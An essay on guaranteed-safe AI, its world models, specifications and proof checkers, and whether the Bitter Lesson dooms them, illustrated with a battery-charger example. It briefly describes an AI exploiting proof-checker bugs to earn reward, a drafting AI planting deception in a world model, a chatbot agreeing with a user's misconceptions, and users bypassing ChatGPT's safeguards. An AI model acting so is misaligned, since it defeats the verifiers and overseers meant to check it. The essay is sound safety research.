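# The bitter lesson and guaranteed-safe AI: can the world models, specifications and proofs be built at scale?

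## What guaranteed-safe AI requires and what the bitter lesson says

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems, or their outputs, only after a separate mathematical check shows that the effects will be acceptable. The check relies on an explicit model of the world and a formal statement of what "acceptable" means. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, each of whom already had a version of the idea. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the current plans of a similar British programme, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has run since mid-2024.

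In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods that exploit ever more computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on what people know about a problem. This lesson conflicts with guaranteed-safe AI because a guaranteed-safe system seems to need human knowledge of a domain, written out precisely.

### Three components and a battery

AI developers mostly rely on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. They want AI systems on which lives may depend to meet the standard that regulators already apply to aircraft and nuclear plants, with the burden of proof on the developer.

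Guaranteed-safe AI has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. The *verifier* is a procedure that checks the system or its output against the specification, relative to the world model.

A toy example makes this concrete. An AI system charges a large battery, and once a minute it picks a charging current $u$ between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The battery must not get hotter than 45 °C. Engineers might write this world model:

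$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 2u_t - 0.1\,(T_t - A_t) + d_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the battery's temperature at minute $t$, and $A_t$ is the temperature of the surrounding air. Full current adds two degrees a minute, and each minute the battery loses a tenth of the difference between the two temperatures. The last term, $d_t$, is the effect of everything the engineers left out, such as ageing cells. They claim to know only that the air never gets above 30 °C and that $d_t$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

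That last technique is called *nondeterminism*. The model lists what may happen without assigning probabilities, so a guarantee has to hold for every case on the list. If the ranges cover everything the real battery can do, the model is a *sound overapproximation*, and anything that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behaviour in the same way, since nobody has an accurate and readable model of a person.

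The specification is short: $T_t \le 45$ at every minute of the charge.

Now suppose the controller never uses more than half current when the battery is above 43 °C. In the worst case, the air is at 30 °C and $d_t$ is 0.5, so the next temperature is at most $0.9\,T_t + 2u_t + 3.5$. If the battery is at 43 °C or below, even full current gives at most 38.7 + 2 + 3.5 = 44.2 °C. If it is between 43 and 45 °C, half current gives at most 40.5 + 1 + 3.5 = 45 °C. A battery that starts at or below the 45 °C limit therefore never exceeds it, for as long as the model holds.

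Those two sums are a *certificate*, a checkable object which shows that the system meets its specification. ARIA similarly describes proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments about a controller combined with a world model. The battery's certificate uses a simple barrier function, $T - 45$, which starts at or below zero and which no step allowed by the model can raise above zero. Finding the rule took some trial and error, whereas checking it took two lines of arithmetic. Certificates for serious systems are usually also harder to find than to check, on a much larger scale.

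The argument also doesn't depend on how the controller works internally. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that the verifier can establish that the network follows the rule or can block any current that would break it. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize that their approach is agnostic about how developers produce the AI system.

Their appendix gives the general definition. A policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over next actions. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The set represents nondeterminism, and for the battery it has one member for each permitted pair of $A_t$ and $d_t$. A specification $\psi$ gives every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates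 that number. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls in a range that people have declared permissible.

The specification should also express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, so somebody has to be entitled to choose the figure of 45. And the world model should cover *all* potential future effects that bear on the specification. The battery model has no term for a short circuit or a fire in the next room. Either would heat the battery by more than half a degree a minute, so the model above does not strictly meet the definition. This matters little in a toy example, but covering all such effects may be most of the difficulty for a system that acts among people.

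### What a guarantee can claim

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not require certainty, although the word "guaranteed" suggests it. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three forms of guarantee, all of which fit the definition.

A plain proof settles a yes-or-no statement, as the two sums did: in this model, the battery never passes 45 °C.

A sound upper bound on a probability is a value that the probability cannot exceed, though it may be much lower. Suppose the battery needs a fan to stay cool. In the model, the fan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing during a charge, and the proof shows that the battery won't overheat if the fan works. Within the model, the chance of overheating during a charge is then at most one in a million.

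The weakest form guarantees only that the verifier's estimate approaches a correct value as the computation grows. The verifier can simulate a great many charges to estimate the chance of overheating, but nobody knows how far off the estimate is at any given moment, because the sampling may have missed some rare combination of a hot day and a worn cell. The definition allows this form. However, Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They put convergence alone at level 6 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

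All three forms are relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an hour's charge in one-minute steps, with $\epsilon$ at one in ten thousand, that is $0.9999^{60}$, or about 99.4 per cent. A policy proved always safe in the model could therefore still have up to about a 1 in 170 chance of being unsafe in the real world. The proof does not supply $\epsilon$, so somebody has to estimate it from real-world observations.

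For this reason, the proposals add a safeguard that works while the system runs. A *runtime monitor* compares sensor readings with what the world model allows and raises an alarm when they don't match. A *backup controller*, simpler and more cautious than the AI system, then takes over and brings the whole system to a safe state.

For the battery, a rise of four degrees in one minute would trigger the monitor, and the backup would cut the current. A self-driving car's backup would have to know how to pull over, because cutting the power at speed would be dangerous. This arrangement can also reduce what needs to be proved. In a variant called the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that a couple of steps ahead the system will still be in a state from which the backup can make it safe, rather than that the AI controller will be safe forever.

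### Who checks the proof

A proof about an operating system or a power grid may be far too long for a person to read, so software has to check it. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people, or other programs, write proofs in a formal language and have every step checked. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, a widely used proof assistant, at Microsoft Research in 2013. He aimed to combine convenient automation with a small logical core that others could reimplement.

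That core, the *trusted kernel*, checks each proof step and must itself be correct. The rest of a proof assistant (the editor, the automation, the search for proofs) can be complex and contain bugs. *What is the kernel?* explains that the assistant translates a finished proof into a minimal language, and a reader who trusts the checker for that language need not trust the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues rely heavily on this property. They note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, and that people then need to understand only those lines, not the AI system or the proof.

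The property has held up well, though not perfectly. Nobody reported a soundness bug, one that would let the kernel accept a false theorem, during the whole life of Lean 3. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) recounts that the developers then extended the kernel in Lean 4 to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro took this as a warning against relying on good intentions, and wrote a second, independent checker. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of Lean's mathematical library. Lean (2026) now lists several such kernels, written in different programming languages, on the grounds that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

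Two bugs in Lean tested this defence in July 2026. On 22 July, Lean fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Six days later it fixed a worse one, which allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even when the proof was checked with the tool that the project recommends for possibly dishonest proofs. One of the independent kernels, nanoda, did not have the second bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

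The kernel is still by far the smallest part that anyone has to trust, and people do find and fix its bugs. The bugs matter because, although a mathematician has little reason to attack a proof checker, training that rewards an AI system for accepted proofs could also reward it for finding bugs to exploit.

### The ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues allow several ways of making a world model or a specification. They rank the options for each separately, by how much safety an option would give *if it worked*, not by how hard it would be to make it work. Options with the same number in the two rankings have no special connection.

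| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by their intuitions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps AI-drafted, that human experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
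| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | (no such level) | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | (no such level) | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

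Learning first appears at level 1 of the world-model ladder. A neural network trained on battery data might predict temperatures better than the formula above, but nobody could read its assumptions. At level 2, the learned system produces causal models, which state what influences what and with what probability. People can at least test whether the system gives enough weight to established scientific models. Level 3 adds a full audit by human experts.

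One way to reach these levels is to have a large language model write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, ordinary code in which some steps are random draws. Such code can be readable by default. Dalrymple and colleagues would place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it, so a program can move up a level without any change to its code if competent people review it. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

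The middle levels of the specification ladder are similar. A level 2 specification might be the English sentence "do not hurt anyone", with an AI system deciding what it means in each case. The battery's limit of 45 °C, which is hand-written and narrow, is at level 3. At level 4 the outer rule is formal, for instance that a robot's arm must stop when a person is within a metre, but a neural network decides what counts as a person. At level 5 an AI system writes the parts of the specification, people audit all of them, and the parts combine into the whole.

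Dalrymple and colleagues rank hand-written world models and specifications near the top of their scales. They put a world model that engineers write themselves at level 4 or 5, because its makers best understand its assumptions and where it stops applying. They rank a comprehensive hand-written specification above one that AI systems write and people audit. But they grant that writing by hand may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

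The amount of modelling that guaranteed-safe AI requires depends on the application, and its proponents' examples vary widely. For a guaranteed translation of a program from one language to another, the world model needs constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. A medical diagnosis system needs a model of the human body, and a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate needs a model of how the climate would respond to each intervention.

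### Sutton's essay

Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wrote *The Bitter Lesson* as a short, mostly historical post on his website.

Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. By Sutton's account, these researchers took the defeat badly and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play chess that way. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous work into avoiding search by exploiting the special features of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than in chess, since programs that played against themselves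 learned to judge how good a position was.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is older. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and won. Deep learning later relied on even less human knowledge and even more computation and data. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks use none of these, Sutton writes, and the only structure still built in is convolution (the same small filter applied all over an image) and certain invariances.

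He sees the same pattern in all four. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying for them. Later this approach plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as though the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict in principle. In practice they tend to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, people grow attached to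 their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation.

His advice follows from this and goes beyond adding computing power. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods a system needs to find and capture this complexity itself. He writes that "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", not agents that contain what people have already discovered.

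Sutton's list of things to leave out is in tension with the ladders, because it includes space, objects and other agents, which would make up a household robot's world model. But all four of his histories are contests over performance, and the chess programs didn't have to come with proofs. Readers disagree about whether the lesson applies to artifacts meant to check a system rather than make it more capable.

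One engineer could write the battery's world model, specification and proof in an afternoon, so that example doesn't show how hard they are to produce at scale. All three would be much larger for a hospital or a national power grid, though the verifier's kernel could stay about as small as it is now. Sutton's history suggests that if people write them, the work will fall behind whatever learned systems can do. Learned systems could write them instead, but then people would need some reason to trust the results.

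## The critics' case: explicit models of the world do not scale

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept that a proof about a world model can be correct. They doubt that anyone can write a world model good enough to make the proof worth having. Combined from several critics and put as strongly as possible, the objection runs as follows:

1. A guarantee about what an AI system will do in the real world is only as good as the world model behind it.
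2. The AI systems that most need a guarantee act on people, living things, institutions and other people's software, so their world models must cover all of these.
3. Writing an explicit model of such things takes more expert labour than anyone will pay for.
4. Even with unlimited labour, the model would be too inaccurate, or too cautious, to support a useful guarantee.
5. Learned systems meanwhile improve with more computation, and don't have to wait for anyone to write down what they know.
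6. So the systems that matter most will have no useful guarantee, or only systems that learned ones have already overtaken will have one.

Proponents accept the first premise, and Dalrymple and colleagues build it into their bound on real-world safety. The dispute is about labour, accuracy and overtaking. People often conflate these three claims, although different evidence bears on each. If AI systems could draft world models, building them would take less labour, but an AI-drafted model of the human body could be as wrong as one written by hand. An accurate model that took little labour to build might still be overtaken. If the only battery charger that anyone can verify takes two hours and an unverified one takes one, many customers will buy the faster charger. The critics' conclusion holds in a given application if any one of the three claims is true there.

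### Proofs about symbols and a landing on Mars

In 2024, Andrew Dickson wrote a long critique of the accuracy of *formal verification*, which derives guarantees by strict deduction from fully specified rules. He objects that such deductions apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A proof is therefore about a description of a machine, and the machine itself may behave differently.

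Dickson's main comparison is with the computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical descent, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software on every mission would have cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

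This comparison shows where formal verification has worked so far, but it doesn't rule out further progress. PropCheck had no model of the landing, and guaranteed-safe AI would add one. Dickson answers that engineers already have physical models of bridges and drones but treat those models' results as estimates. Self-driving cars are his best example. Lives and a great deal of money depend on them, and their makers use formal verification on the cars' internal models of the road, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

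He concludes that the most anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of an AI system's behaviour over a short period. The proponents' own bound, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, shrinks as the number of steps $n$ grows, so the battery's 99.4 per cent for an hour falls to about 87 per cent for a day and practically nothing for a year. To reach 99 per cent for a year, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of an error to about one in 52 million per step. The bound is pessimistic, since many modelling errors do no harm and a runtime monitor may catch others, but somebody would have to show that too.

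### Bodies, brains and other people's servers

Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He writes that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes, and they chose a minimal cell to keep the problem manageable. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

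He thinks a chatbot that might spread misinformation would be even harder to model. Its user could post an answer on social media, put it in a speech or email it to anyone in the world, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to model. The modeller would also struggle to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Even a perfect set of rules needs data about the starting conditions. For the battery, a couple of thermometers would do. For a human body, the modeller would need very detailed data about the state of that particular body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The data came to 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct the map by hand. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of initial data only in a footnote and propose no solution.

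These examples count heavily against any plan to simulate bodies and brains in detail. But a world model can be much cruder than a simulation, provided that it allows everything that can really happen. Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark had proposed the provably safe machines that Dickson criticises, gave a simple example in reply. A weight on a spring obeys the equation

$$m\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx$$

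where $x$ is its distance from the resting position, $m$ its mass and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. One could simulate the weight minute by minute. One could also prove that its total energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, never changes, where $v$ is its speed. Neither term can be negative, so the weight can never get further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the resting position. This short proof covers all future time. Another commenter thought it highly unlikely that anything so neat exists for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks.

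Crude models can also be too loose to be useful, as the battery example shows. Suppose the engineers know little about ageing cells and therefore let the unexplained heating, $d_t$, reach 2 degrees a minute instead of 0.5. In that model, a battery that starts at 20 °C on a hot day could pass 45 °C within eighteen minutes *with the charger switched off*. Nobody could then prove any charging rule safe for an hour, even though the model would still be a sound overapproximation. Critics who say that explicit models are too inaccurate therefore need to change their claim slightly and argue that, for complex systems, any sound model must be so loose that it permits few actions.

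The problem arises in software as well as in messy physical systems. A commenter on Dickson's essay, who strongly supports formal verification, pointed out that programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and expected that proofs of near-perfect security against attack would not be much harder. Proving that the program will never harm anything else is harder, because a series of innocent-looking requests might set off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of that server, including the bug. A cruder model could treat every unfamiliar server as fragile, but that would rule out most uses of the internet.

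Another commenter complained that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. The commenter found Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, though uncharitable, but objected that Dickson then assumes Dalrymple's approach is essentially the same. For example, the simulated human bodies concern whether any DNA at all could do harm, and the commenter thought the actual proposals were narrower.

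The complaint is fair about certainty. Dickson writes that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, but the definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows upper bounds on a probability, and even estimates. He grants that a claim about very rough estimates would be much more reasonable. But these weaker guarantees also need a world model, so his points about complexity and missing data still apply.

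### Whether the framework only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that many papers on formal verification overclaim. He still likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomised inputs, and he estimates that about a million developers use it.

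Hatfield-Dodds says people start with properties that should always or never hold, then move to a specification of what the system does, an implementation that does it, and finally the reality they care about. He sees a substantial gap at each step. With a world model, specification and verifier, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now convince people that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound, rather than that the AI system is safe. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, listing what worries them and asking directly why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

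Moving the problem from the AI system to the world model is worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. It does for the battery, because anyone with a thermometer can test the claim that unexplained heating stays below half a degree a minute, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it will overheat the battery. For a hospital, checking the world model may be as hard as checking the AI system. Hatfield-Dodds does not show that this is always so, but he is right that proponents have to show in each domain that the world model is easier to check.

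### Simulating the world for less than a particle collider

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, had met similar doubts. Very capable AI systems would help people build a formal simulation of the world, drawing on about two million scientific papers. People would check the simulation line by line. Developers would then train a powerful AI system in the simulation and prove that it avoids catastrophic outcomes there. Dalrymple agreed that the simulation would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

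Early commentators doubted this. One, who had spent years simulating quantum chemistry, objected to the claim that the model "only" had to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it. Simulating the atoms in a cube one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and researchers still couldn't reliably predict from such simulations whether a material would be a superconductor. Another found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. This commentator also doubted that anyone could use the plan to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed a minimal test of whether the approach was useful. A third expected the simulation to take closer to sixty years than six.

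A defender replied that the world model was more like a very coarse projection of the world than a simulation. Another reader suggested that developers could reject any action during training that the model could not show to be safe with high confidence. These replies answer the point about superconductors, but they face the same trade-off as the battery with the loose model. A robot factory has to take many actions that a coarse model can't show to be safe.

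The commentators were giving their impressions of a plan that existed only in outline, so their views don't settle the matter. The lack of working examples is better evidence. The people who wrote up the plan had hoped for an early demonstration in a world as simple as that of the video game Super Mario. Two years later, one of them reviewed its progress, found no such prototype, and gave this as the main reason for not recommending "safe by design" approaches to policymakers. ARIA later invited researchers to build small prototypes and gave Atari games as an example of the environments they might work towards.

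### Forty years of Cyc

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a large experiment in writing down knowledge of the everyday world by hand. Two of his earlier programs had made promising discoveries, one in mathematics and the other in a war game, but had then stopped producing new ones. He concluded that a machine needs a vast amount of common sense before it can keep learning by itself, and that people would have to supply it.

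His staff wrote this common sense in formal logic, one assertion at a time. Lenat (1995) gives some examples. People eat only when they are awake. You can normally see a person's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because readers already know them.

Cyc's first plan, from 1985, was to encode some 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work. The team soon decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out. It calculated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including debugging, and forecast that Cyc would know enough by 1995 to learn the rest mostly by reading. In 1995, Lenat expected Cyc to reach that point within another ten years. In 2001, he predicted that it would contain 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical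 person knows.

In *Cyc*, a retrospective on the project, Liu puts its output after forty years at 30 million rules, for 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That comes to nearly seven dollars a rule. The cost fell from about five dollars an assertion before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015, though some of that saving may have come from easier material, such as business rules that customers had already written down. A sevenfold saving over thirty years is small compared with the fall in the cost of computation that Sutton's argument is based on.

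Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that Lenat's company, with 54 employees, sold services to pay for the larger project. Its later customers included banks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc once flagged possible insider dealing because an old organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc answered clinicians' questions about heart surgery. Lenat claimed that 95 per cent of the assertions it used there had been in Cyc before the project began. If he was right, much of the work of writing one world model would carry over to the next. But Cycorp never tested Cyc on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't easily check such claims.

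Cyc still has defenders, though they mostly defend its aim. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment", but admits that he never managed to use it and that it showed the need to go beyond logic alone. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect anyone to replace a language model with Cyc, but insists that somebody must still get machines to represent and reason about common sense. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) attributes Cyc's lukewarm reception outside the company partly to its being a closed system. If that is right, secrecy as well as hand-coding limited its influence.

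Lenat's last defence of his approach is close to the reasoning behind guaranteed-safe AI. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that when a machine reasons from explicit, curated knowledge, people can audit every step and trace the source of each piece of knowledge. They propose combining such a system with language models, whose outputs are plausible but not necessarily correct.

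Cyc is strong evidence about the labour of building world models for some applications and weak evidence for others. Lenat wanted it to cover all of common sense, but the world model for a power grid can omit everyday knowledge about things like food. A household robot's world model would need most of what Cyc's staff spent decades typing in, so the person-years they needed are a reasonable warning of how much work it would take to write that model by hand.

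Cyc's assertions would also have been the wrong kind for a guarantee. Many are treated as true only *by default*, so Cyc can infer that a bird flies and withdraw the conclusion when told that the bird is a penguin. Everyday reasoning can handle exceptions as they turn up, but a safety guarantee has to cover them in advance. Some people eat while sleepwalking, so a proof that relied on the rule about eating would have a false premise. Thirty million such rules would not form a sound overapproximation without finding the exceptions to each.

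### How far the critics rely on Sutton

Cyc fits Sutton's pattern well, since language models picked up a lot of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it out as rules. Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds uses the words "bitter lesson", but Hatfield-Dodds comes close to the idea when he predicts that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Dickson's argument about the future is instead that AI systems able to help much with the modelling will arrive too late.

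The phrase "bitter lesson" does appear in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay about the difficulty of aligning AI systems smarter than people. Its author thinks that the leaders of the field have taken the lesson to heart, and that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to reveal little about how the systems work. This argument is about whether anyone will understand the AI systems themselves, not about world models or proofs. Guaranteed-safe AI does not require that understanding.

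The claim that Sutton's lesson means guaranteed-safe AI will fail therefore goes beyond both his essay and what these critics argue. It also assumes that a model used to check an AI system must keep pace with that system. Cyc provides no evidence for this assumption, because Lenat meant Cyc to be the intelligent machine itself.

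## The proponents' reply: AI drafts the artifacts, people and proof checkers check them

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI plan to have AI systems draft the world model, the specification and the proof. People would check the world model and the specification, and a proof checker would check the proof. Lenat's staff, by contrast, wrote Cyc by hand. The plan builds on a suggestion that Dalrymple and colleagues made before Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticized the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that hand-written world models would be adequate in the most complex settings, and suggested AI-drafted probabilistic programs instead.

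### Ammann on the bitter lesson

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025, gives a detailed version of the reply. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and now directs Safeguarded AI, agrees with the critics that the formally verified systems people rely on today took a great deal of work, even though they are simpler than the ones guaranteed-safe AI would need. Proponents therefore have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than anyone has before, and she expects AI to make that possible.

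She has in mind an assistant for mathematical modelling, like the coding assistants programmers already use. An expert would ask for part of a model, and the assistant would draft it, suggest edits and look for cases the expert had missed. She cited WorldCoder, an AI system that writes a model of its surroundings as program code, as evidence that AI was developing this ability. AI systems could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses about how a domain works, for other AI systems to reason over later.

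Ammann reads the bitter lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of methods that scale well across many parallel processors, such as learning and search. Many other people take it to mean that symbolic approaches are doomed. AI systems learn how to draft world models and find proofs by searching, so more computation should produce better drafts and more proofs. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI called the approach "antifragile to next year's language models", meaning that it gains from each new generation.

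This answers the labour part of the comparison with Cyc. Each rule took Lenat's staff about 80 minutes, and a faster computer did little to shorten that. If an AI system writes the rule, the writing time falls as computation gets cheaper, although somebody still has to read the result.

The proponents' reply answers the rest of Sutton's essay less well. An AI-drafted world model for a household robot would still describe the house in terms of objects and people, which Sutton advised researchers not to do. The model could also be too simple, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

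Ammann adds the condition that world modelling should not be fully automated. If it were, the drafting system's mistakes would end up in the model that is supposed to catch mistakes, and so would any deliberate deception if the system were secretly pursuing its own aims. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and people to be able to audit the finished models in full.

This condition also explains why the world model has to be a separate object, since nobody can audit a model that exists only in a network's weights. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the 2024 paper, Ammann said that the world model in guaranteed-safe AI is best thought of as separate from the AI system. The audit makes AI drafting acceptable, but it is also the step that gains least from more computation, so it limits how far AI drafting can scale.

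### Right without being exact

On accuracy, Ammann answers that a sound overapproximation has to be right but doesn't have to be exact, so the modeller doesn't need the complete data about starting conditions that Dickson demanded.

She applies this to his example of the virus. Predicting how many times an infected person will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But she argues that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any protein it codes for could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test would err on the side of caution and rule out some helpful gene therapies.

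This replaces a simulation of 36 trillion cells with a long list of protein pairs. It would still require a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous one, and Ammann admits that the wider defence system she builds on this idea is too hard for current capabilities.

Omohundro's version needs even less biology. He wants a DNA synthesis machine to make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. A small program, the *gatekeeper*, would sit between the AI system and the machine and block all other sequences. The proof would cover the gatekeeper and its hardware. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but no one would need to express that judgement in mathematics.

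Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and by her account this was good enough to beat most people. The example shows that a crude model can support good performance, but a guarantee would require a certified bound on the error of those springs, which, as she notes, nobody has.

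### The workflow, with the battery

The battery charger can show how AI systems, people and a proof checker would share the work.

People begin by stating what they want, which is hard because each person knows only part of it. An engineer knows the cells, a fire officer knows what risk is tolerable, and a fleet manager knows where the vans are parked. Ammann's current thesis for Safeguarded AI therefore includes tools for *elicitation*, which help people put their goals and assumptions into words. A team led by the start-up HASH has done this work for drug supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes.

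An AI assistant then drafts the world model and the specification. Suppose it produces the same ones as before, with air of at most 30 °C.

Next, the assistant looks for counterexamples, which are consequences of the draft that would surprise the people who asked for it. It might point out that a charger that never switches on meets the specification. The engineers would then also require the battery to reach full charge. This makes the task a *reach-avoid problem*, in which the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another.

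The assistant might also ask about a van parked in a metal shed in August, where the air reaches 38 °C. Nobody had thought of the shed. At that air temperature, the worst case for the next minute is

$$T_{t+1} \le 0.9\,T_t + 2u_t + 4.3$$

and a battery at 45 °C on half current could reach 40.5 + 1 + 4.3 = 45.8 °C. The old proof was correct, but its assumption about the air was false for this van.

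An assistant that just agrees with the expert would do more harm than good here. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, prepared for his interview by discussing the 2024 paper with GPT-4o. He later told listeners that the model had agreed with his misconceptions, and that he stayed confused until about half an hour into the recording.

The engineers widen the permitted air temperature to 38 °C, and then experts audit the whole model and specification. They would want to know, for instance, where the figure of half a degree came from. Ammann argues that as AI systems produce longer proofs, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the assumptions around them, so they should focus on those.

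An AI system, which can be powerful and untrusted, now searches for a charging rule together with a certificate. It might find that full current is still safe up to 43 °C, but that above this temperature the charger may use only a tenth of full current. The two sums become 38.7 + 2 + 4.3 = 45 and 40.5 + 0.2 + 4.3 = 45. The drawback of covering the shed is that a warm battery now charges more slowly on cool days too.

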